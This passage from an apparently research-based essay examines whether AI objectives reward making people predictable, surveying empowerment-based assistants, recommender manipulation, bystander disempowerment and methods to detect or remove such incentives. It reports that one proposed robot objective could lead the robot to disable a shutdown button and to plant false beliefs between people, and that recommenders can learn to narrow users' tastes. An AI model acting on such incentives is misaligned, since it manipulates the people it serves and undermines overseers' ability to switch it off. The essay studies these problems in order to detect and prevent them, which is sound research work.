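Ashton and Franklin judge a change in a person by what that person wants, as in their example of the man who would like to enjoy mushrooms. They distinguish three kinds of preferences. People have preferences about their current preferences, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. People also have preferences about their future tastes and traits, and someone with a guilty pleasure may not want to lose it. Finally, people have preferences about what changes them, and most are happy to change by learning or gaining experience.

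These wishes distinguish the drivers fairly well. Clara wanted to learn about the traffic. Dora, let's suppose, wishes she didn't want to gamble and hopes to stop. Emma has always wanted to get home safely and is glad she wants that. The problem in her case is how she changed, because she would not want a stranger to shape her beliefs by lying to her.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences. Film ratings similarly warn people about a film's content before they watch it. A recommender could also show a user what it has inferred about her, for example that she likes musicals from the 1970s, and let her correct it.

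Telling people what they like may change what they like. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite an experiment in which researchers secretly altered the records of people's stated preferences. The participants often changed their views to match the false records. A user might come to like musicals because an app told her she did. Her deeper wishes may be a safer guide to what she wants. Ashton and Franklin argue that these are more stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness can change deeper wishes too.

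The table applies three tests to cases on which they disagree.

| Case | Is the influence intentionally hidden? | Does it reduce her welfare? | Did someone deliberately change her without her permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends secretly use true articles to stop her drinking | Yes | No | Yes, unless she had agreed to such help |
| A relative openly makes her feel guilty so that she will visit | No | Only if she is worse off for visiting | Yes |
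| An app narrows her tastes by accident | No | Only if she is worse off with narrower tastes | No, though she may not want the change |

### Does being predictable make someone less free?

These definitions are right not to treat predictability as a harm in itself. A woman who never steals is very predictable in a shop, but nobody thinks she is less free than a woman who sometimes does. She acts on reasons she accepts, and those reasons are the same in every shop. Someone who acted on random impulses would be much harder to predict but would have no more say over her own life than Dora has.

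This fits how Susser and colleagues understand autonomy. They define it as self-government, in which a person treats her own reasons as the ones that count. It can't mean the absence of influence, because other people influence everyone. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's description of an autonomous person as "part author of his own life."

The drivers' records look identical while nothing changes. If roadworks slowed traffic on the north bridge, Clara would take another bridge the next day. Dora would still go to the casino, and Emma would wait in the queue because she is afraid of the other bridges. If the quickest bridge changed at random every day, Clara's choices would have 2 bits of entropy, as they did when she picked without thinking, but her reasons would now explain all of it.

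### Predictability and power

The French sociologist Michel Crozier gives a reason to worry about predictability even when people act for their own reasons. In the 1950s he studied a group of tobacco factories and a centre in Paris that processed postal cheques. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, he describes how rules set out nearly everyone's tasks, and exams and seniority determined their careers, so anyone could predict what an employee would do that day and what job she might do later.

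No set of rules could cover everything, and people who controlled one of the remaining uncertainties gained power over everyone it affected. They had more power when there were fewer such uncertainties. Experts benefited because nobody could reduce their work to rules. Crozier adds that, in many French public agencies, even a low-ranking employee who happened to be in the right position could have the decisive say in an important matter.

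Musselin (2024) explains in *Michel Crozier* that the less people depend on others, the more unpredictable they can be, and the more they can bargain over whether to cooperate. Crozier and Friedberg (1980) write in *Actors and Systems* that people with real alternatives are less predictable and harder to lead. They give the example of bishops, who lost much of their authority over parish priests once priests could leave the Church without punishment.

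On this view, power comes from being able to predict other people's behavior while keeping your own hard to predict. A control-maximizing objective rewards something close to this.

Clara could lose out in this way if a company owned the north bridge and knew that she would always use it. The company could charge her almost as much as the time she saves is worth to her. Her decisions would still be her own, but she would have less bargaining power. So predictability can reduce a person's power without reducing her autonomy in the sense that Susser and colleagues have in mind. The loss depends on whether someone else can foresee what she will do and use that against her.

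Crozier also found that predictability can protect people. Superiors who had to treat everyone according to the rules could not play favourites or punish people they disliked, so they had little power over their subordinates. Employees had almost no initiative, but they were also free from other people's whims. They could even resist by following every rule to the letter until work stopped. The rules protected employees because they bound superiors too. A user whose habits an app has learned gets no such protection unless something also limits what the app may do with that knowledge.

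Better prediction can even reduce the pressure on people to conform. Crozier argued that modern organizations needed less conformity than eighteenth-century armies and mills to get equally good results, because they understood human behaviour better. Similarly, the robot with a camera could lose its reason to change the person once it could see what she would do.

### What matters besides predictability

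Four features explain most of the differences between the drivers.

| Driver | Fall in entropy, in bits | What changed her behaviour | Did she agree to it? | Can she go back? | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | A promise | Yes | Yes, if her colleague releases her | Her colleague |
| Beth | 2 | An open rule | Not personally | Only if the city reopens the bridges | Perhaps other residents |
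| Clara | 2 | Accurate knowledge | Yes | At any time | Clara |
| Dora | 2 | A craving | Perhaps to the first visit, but not to the addiction | With difficulty | The casino |
| Emma | 2 | A lie | No | Yes, if she learns the truth | The petrol station |

Whether someone manipulated a person depends mostly on what changed the person's behaviour. The petrol-station owner lied to Emma, and it would still have been a lie if the north bridge had turned out to be the quickest. Consent can change how we judge the same method. If the woman who planned to drink had asked her friends to trick her out of it, most people would say they were helping her.

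Whether the change is reversible affects how serious it is. Emma could change her mind in a minute if she learned that the other bridges are safe, but she never uses them, so she never finds out. Dora already knows the truth about the casino, but knowing it isn't enough to reverse the change in her.

If someone else gains when a person becomes more predictable, that is a reason to look more closely, but it proves little about whether the person was manipulated. Anna's colleague gains from her promise, just as the casino gains from Dora's addiction. Ashton and Franklin point out that a company may also profit from its users' narrower tastes without having tried to narrow them.

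Entropy captures none of these features, since it fell by the same amount for all five drivers. Measuring responsiveness doesn't capture them either, because a dancer and a prisoner can be equally responsive.

Manipulation can also make a person less predictable. Suppose a driver always takes the south bridge until a false rumour makes her afraid of it, and she then picks at random among the other three. The entropy of her choice rises from 0 to 1.58 bits. A test that looked only for falling entropy would miss this manipulation and wrongly flag Clara, who only learned how the traffic moves.

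## Does rewarding human control instead remove the problem?

A robot rewarded for a person's control instead of its own no longer gains by making her easier to predict, because her control depends on what her actions could bring about, not on how well the robot predicts them. But by the earlier argument about noise, anything unpredictable that affects the same outcomes reduces her control, including the robot and the other people around her.

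### Assistants that give a person more options

An assistant with this kind of reward doesn't need to know what the person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants with the reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, E_human is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and c is the weight on that estimate.

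In one simulation, boxes hemmed in a person in the middle of a grid. The assistant could move the boxes but could not see which square she was trying to reach. An assistant that maximized her empowerment got her there in all 100 trials. One that tried to infer her goal from her movements, treating every square as a possible goal, succeeded in only half. It sometimes put a box on the square she wanted, and she then waited beside it, giving the assistant no further clues. But when the assistant had to consider only two squares, including the right one, inferring the goal always worked and took fewer steps than maximizing empowerment (an average of 2.6 instead of 4.8).

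Du and colleagues also tested 20 people on *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A copilot program could override the player's controls. Adding a rough proxy for empowerment to the copilot's reward raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. The proxy was based on how widely the lander's position could vary. When it was given too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing reduces the player's options, so a reward for options alone discourages landing.

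Myers, Ellis and colleagues extended the approach to larger problems in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) and raised a similar worry. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, so an assistant rewarded for preserving people's choices might try to stop them from having children, which nobody wants.

### The machine's own randomness becomes the noise

In the example of the lamp with two switches, the person's random flips reduced the robot's control. If the reward measures her control instead, and the robot flips its switch with probability e where she can't see it, she has 1 − H(e) bits of control. This is highest when the robot always flips its switch or never flips it, so the pressure to be regular now falls on the robot instead of the person.

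Even if the robot always does the same thing, she may not know what that is. She has 1 bit of empowerment whether the robot always flips its switch or never does, but if she doesn't know which, she can only guess how to light the lamp. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) points out that a robot maximizing her empowerment has no reason to commit itself to a course of action, because her beliefs about the robot aren't part of the calculation.

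Some evidence suggests that a machine's predictability helps those around it. *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) had robots predict themselves with the same model they used to predict others. Each robot was penalized when its planned path departed from what that model would lead others to expect. The robots found better paths with less planning effort. In tests with recorded data from human drivers, the method helped even when only one vehicle used it. The penalty rewarded predictability directly, so these results don't show that a reward for human control would produce it.

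### What a person could do and what she does

Empowerment was originally defined as a capacity, the most information an agent's actions could carry about future states. Myers and colleagues instead used what they call effective empowerment, the information a person's actions carry about future states given how she actually behaves. This is easier to estimate because an assistant can observe what she does but not everything she might have done.

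The two measures give different results when she has a habit. Suppose she alone controls a lamp that works perfectly, and each evening she decides whether to turn it on.

| How often she turns the lamp on | Capacity, in bits | Effective empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every evening | 1 | 0 |
| Nine evenings in ten | 1 | 0.47 |
| Half the evenings | 1 | 1 |

Her effective empowerment can never exceed the entropy of her own actions:

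I(A;S⁺) = H(A) − H(A|S⁺) ≤ H(A)

Here A is her action and S⁺ is the future state. An assistant that maximizes this quantity and can influence her habits may therefore gain by making her act more variably. If she wants the lamp on every evening and gets it, the quantity is zero until she starts leaving the lamp off some evenings. A robot seeking its own control over the lamp would instead push her to act less variably.

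This prediction follows from the definition, but nobody seems to have tested it. Myers and colleagues did not test their method on real people. Their hardest experiment paired the assistant with a program trained to imitate human players in the cooking game *Overcooked*. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 with the method from *AvE*. These scores measure how well the pair cooked, not whether a person's choices became more varied.

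*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* comes closest to a test with people, and it relies on the inequality above. It treats text that a language model can easily predict as text that gives the writer little influence. For each point in a sample program, the method finds the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. It then trains the assistant to write that much and stop, so that the person takes over where the next step is hard to predict.

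Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained version whose suggestions had a length limit. They preferred the trained one 78% of the time and accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, versus 6.2% for the other. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. But the study did not compare how varied the resulting programs were, and the assistant learned from a fixed collection of programs, so its training could not reward it for changing anyone's habits. It raises the entropy of a person's next action by choosing when to hand control to that person, who may welcome this even if their choices do not change.

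Myers and colleagues prove that if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees that she does fairly well. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all the states of the world, so varied behaviour is a sign that she is pursuing varied goals. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who wants the same thing every day.

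### When other people are the noise

Suppose there is a third switch, and the lamp lights when an odd number of switches are on. The robot has one switch, the user it serves has another, and the third belongs to a bystander, whom the robot affects but does not serve. If the bystander flips her switch half the time and the user can't see whether she has, the user has no control over the lamp.

The robot can restore the user's full bit in several ways. It could tell the user what the bystander has done, keep the bystander away from her switch, or get her into a fixed habit. It could also watch her with a camera and flip its own switch whenever she flips hers, which leaves her behaviour alone but means the bystander's switch no longer has any effect. With only two switches, a camera removed the robot's reason to influence the other person, but here it lets the robot cancel the bystander's influence.

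In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how much control bystanders lose. They generated 400 small grids with walls and boxes, each containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earned a point whenever they reached their own goal square, which then moved. Fixed path-planning programs controlled both. The assistant could move boxes, and it was rewarded either for the user's empowerment or for helping the user towards an inferred goal. Neither reward took the bystander into account.

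The bystander's loss is the difference between her empowerment with a reference assistant and with the trained one:

D = J(reference) − J(trained)

J is the bystander's empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered her relative to a reference assistant that acted at random. Under this measure, leaving the bystander as she was can count as disempowering her. In one grid, she started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left her there because freeing her did nothing for the user. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box that trapped her.

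Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which a loss must occur. They define a tradeoff action as one that raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ, compared with the reference. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, added up over the episode, and let ε be the most that all its other differences could add to the bystander's empowerment. Then:

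D ≥ ηδ − ε

If the assistant takes ten extra tradeoff actions that each make the bystander lose 0.2 bits, and everything else it does gives her at most 1 bit, she loses at least 1 bit overall. The theorem mostly just adds up losses and gains, since it assumes that the losses are larger. Experiments are needed to find out how often that is true.

The table gives the share of grids in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 grids for each row.

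| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant sometimes did less harm. When an assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment could move any box, it disempowered the bystander in 31% of grids, down from 56%. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had more ways to help the user and so was less likely to get in the bystander's way. The choice of reward made no clear difference for the two weaker assistants but a large one for the two stronger ones.

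Freezing the bystander is the ability most closely related to the incentive to make other agents predictable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant pursuing an inferred goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze her to remove it. They think the other assistant had less reason to freeze her because it already allowed for her movements by calculating the user's empowerment as if she moved at random.

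That explanation is incomplete, because random movement reduces a user's control. If the calculation accounted for the fact that a frozen person stays still, freezing her could still raise the reward. Assuming that everyone, including the user, moves at random does remove the incentive to change people's habits, because doing so would not affect the reward. The random reference assistant may also have frozen the bystander sometimes, which would make the trained assistant look better by comparison. The small fall from 31% to 27% could also be due to chance.

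Most of the other losses had little to do with noise. Some assistants pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal themselves, or used boxes to make a narrow gap and stood in it. As in the example of the person in the doorway, the bystander lost control because they could not reach an outcome. The experiment shows that helping one person can reduce another person's control, but it does not show that assistants make bystanders more regular in order to help.

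One remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the assistant would need to know what actions every bystander could take.

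### Control over things that nobody wants

Adding bystanders to the reward doesn't help if the reward measures the wrong kind of control. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues linked empowerment to a person's ability to attain goals through a chain of inequalities:

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ actual influence ≤ empowerment

Goal revelation is the information that the course of events carries about the person's goal. Actual influence is the directed information from her actions to events.

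The first inequality comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person's goal was whichever one she attained. If she usually succeeds, the guess is usually right, so events must reveal a good deal about her goal. For N equally likely goals that can't be attained together, and an average chance e of failure (no higher than that of a random guess), the floor in its simplest version is:

log₂ N − H(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

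With four goals and a 10% chance of failure, events must reveal at least 1.37 of the 2 bits needed to identify her goal. The second inequality holds because her goal can affect events only through her actions. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over every way she could behave, including the way she actually does.

The chain gives no guarantee in the other direction. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and an assistant can offer her one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives her eight options per step and 9 bits of empowerment over the three steps. The second interface lets her reach one of her four goals at any one of the three steps, or reach no goal at all, which gives thirteen possible histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant maximizing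 her empowerment would choose the board, which leaves her unable to reach any of her goals.

Rewarding goal revelation instead fails in the earlier example of an interface that swaps the results of a person's two goals. Events reveal as much about her goal with the swapped interface as with a working one, so both earn the same reward. The floor, by contrast, depends on whether she gets what she wants, so it is 0.53 bits for the working interface and 0 for the swapped one.

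These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random 50-state environments where every outcome was a possible goal and no interface swapped anything. Even there, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation only 58% of the time. They also derive a second floor that developers could estimate from usage logs, but they don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective.

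### A fair measure of many people's power

In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham proposed an objective that starts from goals and counts everyone. For each goal a person might have, the robot estimates C, her chance of attaining it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is:

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all her possible goals. Because ζ is greater than 1, goals she can reliably achieve count for more. With ζ = 2, two goals she can achieve with certainty give 1 bit, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits.

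The robot then combines everyone's power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

This sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose ξ = 1 and a user and a bystander have 1 bit each, so P = 0. If the robot takes away the bystander's bit, P becomes negative however much power the user gains. An assistant with this objective could not use the user's gain to justify removing the bystander's last bit. The full objective also adds up power over time and discourages uncertainty. The robot favours actions that score well but does not always take the highest-scoring one, since the measure might be wrong.

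Heitzig and Potham derived the robot's likely behaviour in several small models:

- It would limit the number of options it offered, because people make mistakes when they have too many. A robot maximizing empowerment would offer as many as possible.
- It would sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order one time in ten and delays cost little, it would ask once before acting.
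- It would make binding commitments about its own future actions, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

The limit on options may be weaker than it sounds. In the paper's model, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where e is about 2.718 and β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. If β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer about nineteen options, which many people would find overwhelming, and she would choose the one she wanted only 53% of the time.

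This objective does not reward making a person's goals less varied. Someone who wants the lamp on every evening keeps her full power as long as she could have turned it off. The objective may still reward making her act more predictably on whatever goals she has. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot has an incentive to favour any states in which people act on their goals more reliably. The recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation also gained by moving users to where they chose less randomly. Under this objective, though, the reward depends on whether people could attain many different goals, so moving everyone towards one taste would not by itself increase it.

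Each person's chance of success also depends on what other people do. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals. A norm such as driving on one side of the road makes everyone more predictable with little inconvenience to anyone. But they also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other when accurate beliefs would lead to worse results. They suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts.

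The robot might also resist being switched off. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that destroyed it, since destruction would end its help for good. Whether it leaves even the pause button working depends on how useful it is. In a numerical example where its help was worth 10 bits to a person who already had 90, it left the button working only if it expected her to pause it less than about one time in eleven.

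Designers, and perhaps the robot, can also distort the result through the choice of possible goals. If a list contains a hundred versions of one goal and a single version of another, the first will dominate the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing this kind of power could exploit this choice. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that errors in the goals or in the model of human behaviour could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to make the approach fail. They analysed small models by hand and with numerical examples, and left tests with real people to future work.

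## How can the incentive be found before a system is deployed?

Before releasing a system, developers can look for the incentive in its objective, in how it learns, or in what it does in simulation.

### Reading the objective

The easiest check needs only a causal diagram. For the video app with one slot, the diagram has an arrow from the app's recommendations to how strongly the user favours one type of video, and another from that preference to the app's later hits. Carey and colleagues, and later Everitt and colleagues, proved that such a path makes an instrumental control incentive possible.

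The incentive exists if changing only the plan's effect on the user's tastes would change the expected reward. In the earlier example, the best plan for thirty visits spent ten of them on videos she wouldn't watch. That raised cooking's share of her choices from 40% to 80%, so the other twenty visits brought 16 expected hits. Suppose the app followed the same plan, but her tastes stayed as they would have been if it had always recommended cooking. The first ten visits would still bring no hits, and the other twenty would bring 8 expected hits instead of 16. The app therefore has an incentive to control how varied her choices are.

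If the app earns reward only for the current visit, the path disappears. If the app has three slots, a designer might still draw the path, but the test shows no incentive because the app scores a hit whatever her tastes are.

A diagram can also leave out a path that exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram that contains only what the recommender records would miss this difference and the path from recommendations through people's hidden interests to later clicks. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn that modellers often assume a causal diagram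 without much justification, which can lead to mistakes about safety.

A correct diagram shows what an optimal system would gain, but it does not explain why a particular system behaves as it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats that explanation as a question of intention, and proves that incentive and intention share graphical criteria. Telling them apart therefore requires examining how a system learns and what it has learned.

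### Unit tests for learners

Programmers use unit tests to check small pieces of code separately. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* applies this idea to learning algorithms, using two tasks so simple that a learner should act on the incentive if training reveals it.

In one task, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the average penalty for honest predictions is 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number brings an average penalty of about 1.25 for that number and none for the first. As in the bank example, a worse forecast reduces the total penalty by making the world easier to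 predict.

The other task is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers told the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always defect.

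Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Many failed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that made a sacrifice a few steps earlier now has an easier task, so it scores well and gets copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

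The loss was the same with and without this selection, so reading the loss would not have revealed the difference.

Some learners failed even when the method copied the best of them after every step, so selection over a longer period isn't the only cause. The paper suggests that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so is already benefiting.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in a similar way without any selection. It was meant to maximize only immediate reward, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so its experience was mostly of cooperation following cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection following defection, for −0.5. This could make its estimated values for the two actions about equal, even though cooperating always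 earned half a point less than defecting would have at the same step. Setting the horizon to one step therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

One remedy, called context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the task, so the benefit of a learner's sacrifice goes to whichever learner arrives next. In tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

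Context swapping did not work in a larger simulation of a news recommender. Users in the simulation became more interested in the topics the recommender showed them, and types of user who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

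The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did. A weak system could therefore pass a test that a stronger version of it would fail. The researchers also built some change in users into the simulation, and tested whether the training method would increase it.

### Switching off one effect

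These methods can reveal an incentive to change users, but a recommender may gain from the change for reasons other than predictability, such as people clicking more. A switch test would separate predictability from these other reasons by training the same learner in two simulations that differ only in whether recommendations can change how randomly users choose. If the learner reliably ends up with different policies (rules for what to recommend in each situation), it exploits predictability itself.

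The idea fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

The test could also settle whether reallyeli was right to say in the 2021 forum discussion that training would favour extreme content even if that content didn't make people more predictable. Suppose the one-slot app can show ten extreme videos first and then return to the user's favourite type for the other twenty visits. In the first simulation, the extreme videos raise her favourite type's share of her choices from 40% to 80%, and in the second, the share stays at 40%. The table gives the expected hits over thirty visits.

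| Hit rate of the extreme videos | Hits if they make her more predictable | Hits if they don't | Hits without extreme videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| 20% | 18 | 10 | 12 |

If extreme videos have a 50% hit rate, the app shows them in both simulations, and reallyeli is right. If their hit rate is only 20%, the app shows them only when they make her more predictable, and Russell is right.

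The app can benefit from predictability even when the two policies are identical. In the first row, the app gains nine hits by showing extreme videos in the first simulation, and eight of them come from her becoming more predictable. Identical policies show only that the app would have shown the videos even without that gain.

People settle into habits on their own, so the second simulation should let a user's randomness change as it would have under some fixed default recommender. Developers should compare the two policies on the same user histories, because otherwise each policy will be evaluated on users whom its own recommendations have shaped. They also need to repeat the training many times, since two runs in the same simulation can produce different policies by chance.

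Kasirzadeh and Evans use a definition of user tampering that comes close to this test, but it removes all influence on preferences, not just influence on randomness. They do not report training a recommender without that influence for comparison. The simulated centrists, whom the recommender could not polarize, provide a partial contrast, but they also started with different tastes. Even the full comparison would not have isolated predictability, because polarization in that simulation worked by raising click rates.

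The simulation by Carroll and colleagues would suit the switch test better, because it has a separate number, β, for how reliably users pick what they like. The test would keep the long horizon and hold β fixed as users move around the circle.

### Removing the incentive by design

If a test finds the incentive, developers can try to remove it without stopping the system from having any influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from what they call delicate state, a part of the world for which it is hard to write a good reward and which is easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They score each action by the reward it would have brought if the delicate state had developed as it would have under a default action:

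Score(a) = U(a, Z_default)

Here a is the action, U is the total reward, and Z_default is the course the delicate state would have taken under the default action. In the one-slot app, the plan that narrows the user's tastes would score 8 instead of 16. Recommending cooking on every visit scores 12, so the app has no incentive to adopt the plan.

The score doesn't stop a system from responding to changes it didn't seek. In one of their examples, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path along a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round and earns 1 point. If the person is already in the river by accident, this second agent takes the short path. Similarly, an app could adapt to a user who had lost interest in sport for her own reasons.

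Developers have to estimate how the delicate state would have changed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or assuming that it stays the same. The last option is risky if people change a lot. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system relying on an outdated model would serve someone badly if she developed an interest in politics of her own accord.

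Farquhar and colleagues tested all three options in the news simulation from *Hidden Incentives*. Each slowed the change in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. But interests kept changing, because users always became more interested in what they saw, so even random recommendations caused some change. Context swapping slowed the change at first but led to more of it in the end.

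Removing the incentive therefore makes a system safe only if unmotivated influence is harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling. A single example can show that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

A harder problem arises when something else carries the same information as the delicate state. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, describe a mobile game that matches beginners with stronger opponents and earns money when they buy weapons. A beginner who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to overrate the mace and buys one. To remove the incentive, the designers predict purchases from the beginner's original opinion of the weapons. But watching the mace in use also teaches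 her how to use it. Every player who saw the mace changed in both ways, so nobody can tell from the data which change led to the purchase. If the system attributes purchases to the player's new skill, it will keep matching beginners with mace owners, as it did before the designers changed its objective.

A recommender could fail in the same way. Even if it isn't rewarded for narrower user tastes, it may still learn to narrow them if it can use the viewing history that goes with narrower tastes to predict which recommendations will succeed.

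Some of the researchers who developed the incentive diagrams replied that they never meant the absence of a control incentive to guarantee the absence of influence, which could still occur as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the problem is more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating people.

Removing the incentive can also prevent changes that people would welcome. In an example from a comment on the same post, a site shows a user up to five posts in a row, and she leaves as soon as she declines one. She has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. She has only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but if she does, she grows fond of pandas and clicks on all the later ones. Five panda posts bring 2 expected clicks, and five cat posts bring 0.97. A site that gets no credit for changing her opinion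 counts every panda post as a 40% chance, which gives 0.66 expected clicks, so it shows cats. A site that successfully learned to maximize only the next click would also show cats. Both would do so even if she would have been glad to discover pandas.

### What simulated users can validate

Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't identify the effects their method needs. A developer would have to see how a person responds to a series of recommendations while keeping the tastes she would have had without them. A simulation can calculate this directly, and the switch test needs one for a similar reason. The results of both methods therefore apply to real people only to the extent that the simulated users are realistic.

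A simulation, like the one by Carroll and colleagues, can test a learner or a remedy, but it can't show that recommendations affect real people the way they affect simulated users. Every learner will pass the switch test if recommendations never affect how randomly the simulated users choose, but a capable long-horizon learner will probably fail if the designers build in a strong effect.

Learning the simulated users from real data helps, but predicting clicks well isn't enough. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) reviews recommenders that learn how people's tastes change over time, and concludes that they make better recommendations but their effect on those tastes remains unclear. A model may correctly predict that people who watch many cooking videos will watch more of them, without identifying how much is due to recommendations and how much to an existing interest. Carroll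 and colleagues reduced this problem by training their user model on 10,000 records gathered under a mixture of recommenders. The model predicted preferences well even when its assumptions about how users choose were somewhat wrong, but the records came from simulated users whose tastes followed a known kind of rule.

Language models can also play the users, as they did in the study of chat assistants by Williams and colleagues. They can respond to arguments that no programmer anticipated, so they may reveal strategies that a simulation with three kinds of video cannot represent. They are less suited to measuring predictability, because how randomly a language model answers depends partly on its sampling temperature, which the developer chooses. Erasing the simulated user's memory between conversations would remove all lasting influence, not just influence on randomness. Newer models may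 imitate people more convincingly in conversation, but that is little evidence that a simulated user's habits would change over months as a person's would.

A better check is whether a simulator can reproduce the results of randomized experiments that were not used to build it. A simulator that predicted the fall of about 0.1 bits in the Spotify experiment would have captured some of the effect of recommendations on variety, which a simulator could miss entirely even if it predicted which podcast each person would play next.

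## How can the effect be measured in people who use a system?

Suppose a video app predicts which video a user will pick next, and over a year its accuracy rises from 40% to 70%. The app may have learned more about her, for example that she watches news in the morning. It may be offering her fewer videos to pick from. Or she may have changed in a way that makes her more predictable. Accuracy is the same in all three cases, so it can't show on its own whether she has changed.

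In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have on people's preferences in practice. Freitas-Groff's proposal to compare users and non-users in the same environment is a good start, and researchers could extend it to separate the three explanations.

### Separating the person from the model and the menu

The extended experiment combines three methods:

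- Researchers assign people at random to different recommenders, so the groups differ only by chance at the start.
- They freeze a copy of a prediction model before the experiment and later test it on people's new choices. The frozen copy can't improve by learning.
- Every few weeks, they show everyone the same standard menu, with new videos of each type in random order. No recommender has any say in what is on it.

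The frozen model can mislead researchers who use it alone. Suppose a user starts out picking cooking 40% of the time and sport, news and music 20% each. The frozen model always predicts cooking. If she comes to pick cooking 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, the model's accuracy rises to 70%. If she comes to pick sport 70% of the time and the other three 10% each, its accuracy falls to 10%, although she has become just as regular. The entropy of her choices from the standard menu is the same in both cases.

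| What has changed | The app's accuracy on its own menu | Frozen model's accuracy on the standard menu | Entropy of her choices from the standard menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app has learned more about her | Rises | 40% | 1.92 bits |
| The app has narrowed its menu | Rises | 40% | 1.92 bits |
| She now prefers cooking more strongly | Rises | 70% | 1.36 bits |
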